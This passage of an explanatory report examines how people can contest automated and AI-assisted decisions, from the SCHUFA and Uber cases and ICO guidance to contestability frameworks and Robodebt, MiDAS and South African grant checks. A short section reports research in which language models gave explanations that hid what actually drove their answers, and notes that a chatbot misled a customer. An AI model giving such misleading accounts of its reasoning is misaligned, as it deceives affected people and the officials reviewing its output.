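5. It considered what would follow if only the lender's refusal counted. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes its concern that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" would risk circumvention of Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection.

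The gap was partly a lack of information. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that an applicant could not have used the GDPR to demand the logic of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. The bank generally could not have supplied the logic either, because it did not have it.

The court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

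The ruling undermines the claim that a recommendation has no effect until a person acts on it, because acting on it can be almost automatic. But the court did not say how strongly a recipient must draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. The ruling depends on the factual finding about what banks did with low scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If another court found that lenders used a different score as one factor among many, that score would probably not count as a decision.

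Refusal rates alone do not show how strongly a lender relies on a score. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may be following the score, or they may be studying each application and agreeing with the score because it is accurate. The bank's decisions on low-scoring applicants with otherwise good records would be more informative. A rejected applicant has no access to those applicants' files, so a regulator or a court would have to obtain them.

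It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one office both scores a claim and decides it. The concern about missing information is weaker there, since the claimant can ask the same office about the score and the decision. But the broad reading of "decision" does not depend on the number of organisations, so a claimant could argue that a benefit office's own fraud score is a decision if officers nearly always follow it.

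Even where the ruling applies, people may need to appeal the final decision too. An applicant who gets SCHUFA to correct her score still has to persuade the bank to reconsider, because SCHUFA cannot grant the loan itself.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, largely for decisions in which it found no human involvement. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, the case began in 2020 with a complaint to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

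The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, for example when a driver appeared to have taken needless detours to raise fares. The authority found that the systems also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. According to the CNIL, the central finding was a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

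Uber disputes much of this. The company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that the fine is disproportionate, because only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Newsbeast, *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*). That figure excludes fraud suspensions and other years. Uber also told reporters that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). The European Data Protection Board's summary of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, states that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has given a final ruling.

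If the finding survives the appeal, it will matter especially for flags. A fraud flag that goes to an investigator is a recommendation, but one that immediately blocks an account is a final decision in the sense that matters to the driver, even if Uber calls the block temporary. The same is arguably true of a flag that makes a benefit office automatically stop payments while it investigates. A supporter of a single appeal can accept this, as long as "final" means the act that affects the person rather than the last step in the office's procedure.

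The fine is less informative about cases in which a person takes part but contributes little. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed that problem in a separate 2023 case brought by drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

### When human involvement is meaningful

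Regulators have tried for years to define when human involvement is more than symbolic. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the person must have real influence on the result. In 2019 the ICO said that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions might count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO added that reviewers need authority to override the system and confidence that they will not be penalised for doing so.

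The latest UK guidance is more detailed. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is a draft from March 2026, written after Parliament changed the law on automated decisions. It asks for a human who will:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
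- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO does not present these criteria as a complete list, but the human should meet them every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are therefore not enough. If staff check 50 of 1,000 automated refusals, the other 950 still have no meaningful human involvement. People who only design the system or enter data into it do not count as meaningfully involved. The involvement also has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, so an appeal cannot supply it afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls a review after the decision "human intervention" and distinguishes it from human involvement in making the decision. Under the ICO's approach, drivers' ability to challenge deactivations, which Uber points to, would not make the original decisions human ones.

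In the draft's example of a decision that passes, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who has been late a certain number of times, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. That data is simple enough for a manager to check quickly, unlike a sixty-page disability claim.

Two invented officials, Ruth and Martin, each work seven and a half hours a day without breaks. Ruth reads each file before she looks at the AI recommendation, and decides six claims a day. Martin opens the recommendation and confirms or changes it, 200 times a day. Ruth therefore has 75 minutes per claim, and Martin has 135 seconds. If each file has sixty pages and a page takes a minute to read, Ruth has fifteen minutes left to compare her view with the recommendation and write her reasons, while Martin has only two and a quarter seconds per page.

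| ICO criterion | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the decision in time to affect it | Yes | He acts in time but can assess very little |
| Can influence the outcome | Yes | Formally, but he rarely has grounds to |
| Has authority to change it | Yes | Yes, unless changes make him miss his target |
| Understands the system | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Takes the relevant data into account | Yes | Mostly the recommendation itself |

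Ruth probably passes if she has the training. Martin probably fails for claims like these, even though he can legally reject any recommendation. The ICO's draft sets no minimum time, and 135 seconds could be enough to check whether someone was late for work.

Martin could also divide his time unevenly. Suppose 180 of his 200 recommendations are to grant the claim, and he spends fifteen seconds on each. He then has about twenty minutes for each of the twenty proposed refusals. That is only a third of the time he would need to read a file, but it might be enough to check the medical letters, and the people facing a refusal have the most to lose from a quick check. An average time per case can therefore make an office look worse than it is, or better than it is if staff spend most of their day on a few difficult files.

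Ruth's method is expensive. An office would need 34 officials working at her pace to get through Martin's 200 claims, which is why offices want recommendations in the first place. Nor does reading the file first guarantee independence, since she may still change a sound judgment when she sees that the system disagrees. (Experiments on automation bias bear on how often people do this.)

A supporter of a single appeal can say that the law already covers both officials. Ruth's claimants can appeal her decision in the ordinary way, and Martin's can also use the rules on solely automated decisions, because he was not meaningfully involved. This is a good answer if the decisions are classified correctly. But the office classifies them first, and it has fewer duties if it describes Martin as the decision-maker. His claimants cannot tell from their letters how he decided.

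Organisations also seem to get this classification wrong. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's finding that many employers using such tools were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", and reports that they did not realise this. Thirty employers are too few for a reliable rate, and recruitment may differ from public administration. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

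In its draft guidance, the ICO tells organisations to record how the human was involved. A log of when Martin opened each file, which documents he viewed and how often he changed a recommendation would make it much easier to dispute the office's classification. The guidance is not yet final, though. The ICO plans to use it to inform a statutory code, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed ICO guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

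Australian lawmakers have avoided making disclosure depend on this classification. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies certain uses of programs that make or inform decisions with significant effects on people. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that the duty can cover a program whose output is a key factor in a human's decision, so it could apply to Ruth's office as well as Martin's. But a privacy policy describes an organisation's general practice, so a claimant who reads it will not learn what the system recommended in her case or how long an official spent on it.

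## The view that systems must be built to be challenged

People who hold this view think developers have to prepare for appeals while building a system, because much of what an appeal needs is difficult or impossible to add later. A right to appeal is of little use if the office has kept nothing to examine. The claimant with the back injury could not inspect the AI summary if the office had not kept it, which was the problem with the Chinook spreadsheets in *Ocran*.

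### Why an appeal added later can fail

The simplest requirement is a record of the system's output, the documents it used, and the version of the model. An office that kept only the documents might run the claimant's file through its current model, get a summary that mentions both doctors, and honestly tell her that it found no fault.

An appeal reviewer also needs to see the reasons for a recommendation in order to test them. A score of 82 alone gives the reviewer nothing to compare with the file. A developer could make the software cite a page for every sentence of a summary, so that anyone could see that it had used nothing from the second doctor's letter. Adding citations to a finished product may mean replacing the model or renegotiating a contract, and an office has little reason to do either for one appellant.

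Even a successful appeal can leave the system uncorrected. A claimant might receive her money while the fraud flag that led to the refusal stays in the database. Her next claim would go to the fraud team too, and so might a housing application if another office uses the same database.

*Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), a tool for assessing the risks of AI systems, adds that systems handling very large numbers of cases make it hard for people to reach the decision process and object. Developers should therefore plan early for a way to object and build it into the interface. According to *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, give developers no guidelines for turning legal provisions into system requirements. For example, an engineer cannot tell from a right to contest a decision what the system must log or for how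 long.

Most of the Australian respondents whom Lyons and colleagues studied thought of contesting as something that happens after a decision, such as an appeal, rather than something to design into a system. An appeal is sometimes good enough, for instance when a tribunal decides the case afresh from the original letters. Design matters more when the reviewer cannot easily redo the system's work, as with a score that depends on patterns in thousands of other files.

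### Contestability by design

Marco Almada developed the idea in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) because he saw two problems with the right to human intervention. It was unclear whether the right covered only decisions made without human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. Even where the right clearly applied, people might lack the information to use it, or the person who intervened might introduce their own biases. Almada concluded that providing a way to contest decisions must be a requirement at each stage of a system's life. His minimum, which Lyons and colleagues quote, is that users and third parties can "effectively seek human intervention" in an automated decision.

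The minimum of human intervention may not get the claimant an answer, since an officer who rereads the same summary and confirms the refusal has still intervened. Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the GDPR's right to contest should be an architectural principle for building systems, and that it involves more than human intervention or general opposition to the outcome. On this reading, the system has to support an exchange of arguments about the claimant's particular case.

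The design researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues turned the literature into a framework, which they summarise in *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023). It has five features for the system and six practices for the people who develop it. The features are:

- built-in safeguards, such as a second system that checks each output and sends disagreements to a person;
- interactive controls that let an officer, and sometimes the affected person, correct an output or add context;
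- explanations of how the system behaves, including why its output is supposed to be a good one;
- a way to request human review;
- tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system as a whole.

The practices begin before anyone writes code, when developers try to anticipate harms and set limits on the system. They then let the people whom the system will affect dispute the choices of data and model. Developers also check quality during development and after deployment, reduce risks in the surrounding organisation (for example by training staff), and accept third-party oversight.

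Early disputes could prevent some appeals. If disability claimants had seen a prototype of the summary tool, one of them might have asked how an officer would know that the tool had read every medical letter. Developers could easily add a line to a prototype reading "2 letters in file, 1 used". But they can also treat consultation as a formality and ignore what participants tell them. The framework does not say how much influence participants should have, and *Contestable Camera Cars* acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework and that it lacks guidance and examples for practitioners.

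### Scoring a system

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, tried to make contestability measurable. They reviewed 92 papers, using a language model to help extract the findings, and defined contestability as a property that lets affected stakeholders challenge, scrutinise and influence "either the immediate outcomes or future decision-making processes". Because of the "or", a system meets this definition if a claimant's objection improves next year's model, even if the refusal of her claim stands.

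Their formal version sets conditions at two levels. For explanations, every stakeholder must get an explanation of every decision and be able to act on that explanation, given their abilities. For the system, each stakeholder must have at least one possible case in which their challenge would correct the decision or change the system. The overall measure is a weighted sum of these two conditions and the lowest success rate among stakeholders.

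The framework then lists 21 criteria in five clusters:

- **Preconditions:** affordable and accessible procedures; several channels, with help from advocates; adaptation to language and culture; and information about the right to contest.
- **Process:** explanations that show how to contest; the ability to challenge intermediate data and assumptions; a real possibility of changing the outcome; immediate human override in critical systems; and protection from retaliation.
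- **Governance:** secure logs; access for regulators; named people responsible for handling and escalating challenges; and clear limits on what people can contest.
- **Adaptation:** learning from past challenges; monitoring of barriers; design with affected people; safeguards in proportion to risk; and information about what a successful challenge would change.
- **Infrastructure:** privacy; technical security; and published statistics on outcomes.

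An assessor scores a system with a questionnaire covering eight properties. For each property, the assessor divides the points by the maximum and multiplies the result by a weight. The total score is the sum of the eight weighted results. Moreira and colleagues apply this method to a hospital system that helps radiologists read chest X-rays and to a bank's automated loan system.

| Property | What earns full marks | Weight | X-ray system | Loan system |
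|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | A model explainable by design | 0.30 | 1/2 → 0.150 | 1/2 → 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | Access for end users as well as experts | 0.12 | 1/2 → 0.060 | 1/2 → 0.060 |
| Traceability | Detailed, lasting and accessible logs | 0.12 | 6/10 → 0.072 | 7/10 → 0.084 |
| Built-in safeguards | Any safeguard | 0.12 | 1/1 → 0.120 | 1/1 → 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | Regular updates in response to feedback | 0.10 | 1/2 → 0.050 | 0/2 → 0 |
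| Auditing | An independent external audit | 0.10 | 1/2 → 0.050 | 1/2 → 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | Ten features, such as no fee and clear timelines | 0.07 | 2/10 → 0.014 | 3/10 → 0.021 |
| Quality of explanations | Top user ratings on ten statements | 0.07 | 25/50 → 0.035 | 20/50 → 0.028 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.513 |

Moreira and colleagues report a total of 0.44 for the loan system, but their rows add up to 0.513, so the total given here is a correction. They also report about 0.32 for a third example, a news recommender, whose scores add up to 0.376.

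The larger problem is that a system can score well even when the people it affects cannot contest it. The X-ray system scores above one half, although patients cannot contest its output, have no formal appeal and are not told of any right to contest. It also scores higher than the loan system, whose decisions applicants can appeal. The loan system gets full marks for safeguards even though the bank gives no guarantee against retaliation. Openness and ease together carry a weight of only 0.19, so a system that nobody could contest might score as much as 0.81.

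The formal definition would have detected the patients' position better, since it includes the lowest success rate and theirs is zero. A simple repair would be to require access and the power to change an outcome before a system gets a score. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is subjective and may not suit every field. They also allow other weights, as long as explainability remains the most important property. An office could still use the questionnaire as a checklist when buying a system, and demand a missing log or appeal channel, without relying on the total score.

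### Challenges tied to stated norms

A checklist can establish that an appeals channel exists, but an appellant still has to argue that something went wrong. The French researchers Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer proposed that each challenge refer to a norm, a standard for a good outcome that comes from outside the system. Without one, an office could defend a high fraud score by saying that the model gives high scores to similar files, which would judge the model only against its own output.

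Suppose the benefit office has a norm that a summary must mention every medical letter from the past year. The claimant cites the norm and supplies her copy of the second doctor's letter, dated four months before the claim. The office can reply that the letter arrived after the deadline or that the summary did mention it, or it can admit the error. Nobody has to understand the model to settle the dispute.

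Several other proposals shift attention from how a system works to the standards it should meet. *Contesting Automated Decisions* (Bayamlıoğlu, 2018) analyses automated systems through the norms embedded in their behaviour. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) suggests combining rule-based methods with established software engineering to handle challenges to opaque systems. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that affected people need justifications as well as descriptions of how a system works. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) calls for decisions to be justified in the eyes of the people who receive them. This is a higher bar, because a claimant might accept that the office followed its norm and still think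 the norm is bad.

Norms work differently for a model that learns from data, because developers usually cannot prove that it will always follow a rule. They can test it on a sample and require, for example, that fewer than one summary in a hundred omits a recent letter. This norm is useful to an auditor but does little for the claimant, because the model can meet it and still omit a recent letter from her summary. She also needs the rule about individual summaries.

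### Recommendations as arguments

Computational argumentation, a branch of AI, represents the considerations on each side of a case as a network of arguments that attack or support one another. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, advocate it as a basis for contestable systems. An appellant can challenge a particular argument or add one, and the system then recalculates the result.

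One method of calculation is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debates". Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before anyone considers the arguments for and against it. The method has three steps.

1. Combine the attackers. Subtract each attacker's strength from 1, multiply the results together, and subtract the product from 1. Call this *a*. If there are no attackers, *a* is 0.
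2. Combine the supporters in the same way to get *s*.
3. Adjust the base score *b*. If the supporters are stronger, the final strength is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*). Otherwise it is *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*).

In an invented version of the disability claim, the main argument, that the claimant meets the criterion of being unable to sit for long, has a base score of 0.5. The first doctor's letter supports it with a strength of 0.4. An assessor's note that she sat through a forty-minute interview attacks it with a strength of 0.7. The attack is stronger than the support by 0.3, so the argument's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. A system that recommends refusal below 0.5 would recommend it here.

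The claimant appeals and submits the second doctor's letter, which explains that she had taken strong painkillers for the interview and could not get up the next day. This letter has a strength of 0.8 and attacks the assessor's note. No other argument supports the note, so its strength drops to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.14. The first doctor's letter is now stronger than the note by 0.26, and the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.63. The system now recommends payment, and an appeal reviewer can see which evidence changed the result.

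*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the links between arguments also have weights from 0 to 1. A weight represents how much one argument matters to another, and the system multiplies the first argument's strength by this weight before applying the rule. The calculation above implicitly gives every link a weight of 1. What the paper calls the contestability problem is to find weights that would give the main argument a desired strength.

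They prove that, for networks without loops, the strengths reachable in this way form a continuous range, and they show how to find its ends. In the disability example, the range runs from 0.15, when only the assessor's note counts, to 0.70, when only the first doctor's letter counts. An appellant who wanted 0.8 would need new evidence or a different base score, because changing the weights could not produce that strength.

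Yin and colleagues also measure how sensitive the result is to each link. Lowering the weight of the painkiller argument from 1 to 0.9 reduces the claim's strength by 0.028, while the same cut to the first doctor's letter reduces it by 0.020. The reviewer should therefore check most carefully whether the painkillers explain the interview. An algorithm uses these sensitivities to adjust the weights gradually until the main argument reaches the target.

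That algorithm suits the paper's example, a film recommendation, better than it suits a benefit claim. If a viewer thinks a film deserves 0.3 and the system gives it 0.827, the system should use weights that match her taste, but a claimant's wish to be paid is no reason to give the assessor's note less weight. In a public office, the method can show what a reviewer would have to believe for the claim to succeed, but the reviewer must still decide whether to believe it.

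### Objections and the designers' replies

Critics of norm-based challenges point out that somebody has to write the norms, and that this is harder for a conference than for a benefit office that can start from a legal definition. A written list can also exclude good objections that nobody foresaw, and officials may change a rule while making it precise enough for software, as Citron found in Colorado. Designers can reply that an office without written norms still applies some standard, and that an appellant cannot dispute a standard she cannot see. This reply is convincing for procedural norms, such as the one about medical letters. It is less convincing for a norm that a paper must be novel, because the paper's author and the organisers would still disagree about much the same thing as before.

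Numerical strengths give people something else to dispute. In the disability example, the recommendation depends on the 0.8 assigned to the painkiller argument. At 0.45, the claim would end up at about 0.51 and the system would recommend payment. At 0.40, it would end up at 0.49 and the system would recommend refusal. No doctor or official could defend a difference that small. The structure also affects the result. If the office had recorded the second letter as direct support for the claim rather than as an attack on the assessor's note, the result would have been 0.59 instead of 0.63.

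Officials weigh evidence anyway, and a visible number is easier to challenge than a private impression. But the number can still be wrong, and an exact-looking 0.49 may discourage a reviewer from questioning it. An office could avoid some of this by using the network to show which pieces of evidence counter others, and leaving a person to weigh them.

Language models pose a harder problem, because the reasons they give may not be what produced their output. In a 2023 experiment on models of that time, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged sample questions so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. In their scoring questionnaire, Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that generated narratives of this kind lack true causal insight, but they still give them one point, the same as methods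 that analyse a model's behaviour after the fact.

One could reply that an appeal does not need the true cause of a decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that an algorithm's ability to show why its decision is correct does more for contestability than openness about its inner workings. Such a justification is enough for the claimant if her complaint is that the evidence does not support the refusal, since she can check the stated reason against her doctors' letters, but not if she suspects that the model marked her down for her nationality. In a borderline case, a language model could write a respectable justification for either result, and that justification would hide whether her nationality had counted against her.

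Argumentation offers a different reply, which is to calculate the recommendation from the arguments so that they determine it. Yin and colleagues mention earlier work that does this with language models that check factual claims, and lets people change an argument's score or add their own arguments. If a model supplies the arguments and scores, nobody may know why it gave the assessor's note a score of 0.7. But a reviewer can replace that score and see whether the recommendation changes, which a free-standing explanation doesn't allow.

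### What people have tested

There is very little evidence from people who were contesting something. Yin and colleagues tested their algorithm on randomly generated networks. Some had between 10 and 100 arguments and resembled recommender systems, and others imitated small neural networks with up to 904 links. The algorithm always reached its target, typically within seconds, but the target was always the midpoint of the reachable range, so a solution was certain to exist. They leave user studies and tests on real applications to future work.

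Moreira and colleagues' questionnaire calls for a user study, but they describe none behind the explanation ratings in their examples. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) notes that little of the knowledge about contestable design has been evaluated with practitioners, and sets out to evaluate a design metaphor for public AI. Even if practitioners find a design useful, that does not show that a refused claimant could use it.

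Such a claimant would probably send a letter rather than type an argument with a strength of 0.8 into a network, and an official or a language model would have to turn her letter into arguments and scores. That step could lose the sentence about the painkillers, just as the original summary lost the doctor's letter, so she would need to be able to see and correct the network before anyone calculated the result.

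## The view that individual appeals leave systematic errors in place

People who hold this view accept that an appeal can help the person who makes it, but object that the faulty rule or model stays in use and keeps producing the same error for everyone else. An appeal reviewer decides one case, usually has no power over the office's software, and never sees the people who did not appeal. An office can even protect a bad system by paying every appellant who wins and never taking a ruling to a higher court. This avoids a binding decision on the rule itself and costs little as long as few people appeal.

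Suppose an AI tool leaves a decisive medical letter out of its summary in 100 of a benefit office's 5,000 refusals. Ten of those claimants appeal, and all ten win. The other 90 still lack money they should have, and the next 5,000 refusals will include about 100 more with the same error.

The best-known evidence comes from older, mostly rule-based automation in Australia, Michigan and South Africa. The software often made the final decision, so these cases are better evidence of how appeals affect a faulty system than of what happens when an official adopts an AI recommendation.

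### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, relied on income averaging. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who then headed the federal appeals tribunal, describes the method. The department took the income an employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights it covered. If the average exceeded what the recipient had reported, she had to explain the difference. If she did not reply, or the department found her explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed an overpayment and added a 10% fee.

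A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and correctly report no income while on benefits for the second half. If the employer's figure covered the whole year, averaging it would show her earning A$500 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch of this kind was treated as a recommendation. An officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, the mismatch usually led to a debt with no official involved. The department's lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the department began a pilot in 2015 and ran the scheme until June 2020. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

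Many people who appealed were successful. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, counted 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal questioned the use of averaging, according to Kyrou. (A minister told parliament the figure was 424, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.) In about 114 other decisions, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances. The tribunal's first tier sat in private and published nothing. The department appealed none of its losses to the second tier, which usually publishes its decisions.

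In March 2017 a tribunal member, Professor Terry Carney, held that averaging could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He had ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered. The department then concluded that it had no grounds to challenge his decision, but it did not tell the tribunal about the decision in later cases, although it should have. It justified continuing to use averaging on the grounds that tribunal members disagreed about it, although about four-fifths of the decisions the Royal Commission counted went against averaging.

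In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against challenging one of these decisions because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the lack of appeals had "shielded" the responsible department from adverse publicity.

Poor organisation also contributed. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read Carney's decision, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year. The larger problem was that the department had no system for reviewing the decisions and identifying the legal points they raised, as the Royal Commission found in a passage quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's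 *Learning from merits review* (2024).

Court cases ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid backed a test case by Madeleine Masterton, and the department cancelled her debt before the Federal Court could rule on it. A second client, Deanna Amato, also got her money back but continued her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded in court that her debt had no legal basis. A class action then brought A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The judge who approved the settlement wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them to a court. Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), later found that two of six people referred to it over the scheme had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

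### Michigan and South Africa

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, an older rule-based system, in October 2013. It compared claims with employers' records and could find a claimant guilty of fraud without an official's involvement. Claimants in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* described how the agency had notified them. The system sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which people who had stopped claiming had little reason to check. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, the system treated the silence as grounds for finding fraud. Claimants then had thirty days to appeal, and some learned of the finding only when the state took their wages or tax refunds. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment.

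The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 fully automated findings, not an independent audit. By 2017 the agency had judged 85% of about 40,000 such findings wrong, along with 44% of about 22,600 findings in which a person had taken some part. The 44% figure is the most relevant to AI recommendations. It suggests that human involvement removed many errors but still left a very high error rate, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

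The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. When it settled another federal lawsuit in 2017, it committed to reviewing its earlier findings, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. An individual appeal could have helped only people who learned of the accusation in time to file one.

In South Africa, the appeal process was part of the problem. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with no income and no other grant. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, explains in an article carried by allAfrica that regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases made the result of an automated check definitive. The software looked for income in bank accounts and government databases. It could count a loan, or money received for somebody else, as income, and the databases contained many errors.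 Applicants also had to appeal online, so people without internet access needed help to apply or appeal.

Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and he attributes the fall to the new process. The figures do not separate people whom the agency wrongly refused from people who did not qualify. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025, the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and as of August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case.

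### A study of 43 disputes

Three notorious failures cannot show how disputes over automated systems usually go. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied a larger group of disputes, none of which involved those three. They found 87 candidates by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "lawsuit", "protest" and "petition", and by adding cases from news reports and two earlier academic studies. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer introduced new themes. One researcher coded all 43 cases in the final sample, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about twelve cases, mainly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and resolved the differences by discussion.

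According to their case table, affected individuals took part in 26 of the 43 disputes but acted alone in only two. In one, a customer won compensation from Air Canada after its chatbot misled him about a fare. The other, a lawsuit over voice recordings at McDonald's drive-throughs, ended without a remedy. Public-interest groups took part in 31 disputes, professional bodies, unions or employees in 14, and regulators in 12.

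Organisations responded by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting who could challenge them, defending the system, withholding information, or conceding a little and delaying the rest. Arkansas's older scoring tool for home care is the clearest parallel to Robodebt. In 2016 nearly half of recipients had their hours cut sharply. Officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a system-wide audit. They also argued that plaintiffs had to exhaust their individual appeals before going to court. A court rejected that argument, and the state replaced the tool in 2019. Such concessions and delays were not typical of the sample, appearing in about six disputes in the table. Organisations defended their systems in twenty disputes and tried to avoid scrutiny in sixteen.

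The outcomes complicate the case for collective action. Organisations abandoned the contested system or plan in sixteen disputes, but the table records compensation or restitution for individuals in only seven, and only four disputes had both. Some of the abandoned projects had not yet harmed anyone, but in other cases a campaign could stop a system without winning compensation or restitution for people the system had already harmed.

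None of these counts is a reliable estimate of frequency. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public sources and so mostly captured high-profile disputes. One of the academic studies they drew on was about discontinued systems, which probably inflates the number of abandonments. The sample also extends well beyond decisions about individuals, to a data centre and a hunger strike. Some coding looks doubtful too, since a McDonald's wage case is counted as compensated but described as still in litigation. Above all, the method would miss an appeal that led an office to find and correct a fault without publicity, so the study cannot show that such appeals are rare.

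### Remedies for a whole group

A group complaint or class action lets people share costs that none of them could justify alone, such as expert analysis of a program, which Citron thought courts would consider too expensive for one claimant. It can also lead to an order that covers people who never appealed. But it can be very slow. In the Idaho care-budget case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state agreed in 2017 to replace its formula, but Pi and colleagues report that in March 2025, thirteen years after the lawsuit began, a court held the state's health department in contempt over the delays.

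An audit does not need a complainant. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government consider a body with power to audit automated decisions, and that departments let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. An expert who compared the averaging rule with the benefits legislation could have found the legal problem before anyone received a debt notice. An auditor would check an AI summary tool by comparing a sample of its summaries with the original files, including those of people who did not appeal. But an audit does not compensate anyone and may not lead to any correction. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites research on New York City's bias audits, which established procedural compliance and left remedies to other mechanisms.

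An ombudsman can investigate a pattern of errors in response to complaints or on its own initiative, but normally can only recommend changes. Australia had one throughout Robodebt. The preface to the inquiry's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), lists the Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal among the institutions that failed to hinder the scheme. Collective oversight can therefore fail in the same way as individual appeals if a department is free to ignore it.

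Public registers list the AI systems an office uses. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed the entries for all 409 systems. They found that departments used 86% of the systems internally, and that the entries contained much more about technical capabilities than about officials' discretion, training or handling of uncertainty. They concluded that registers like this risk offering "visibility without contestability". They did not audit the systems, so their findings concern what the public can learn from the register, not how well the systems work.

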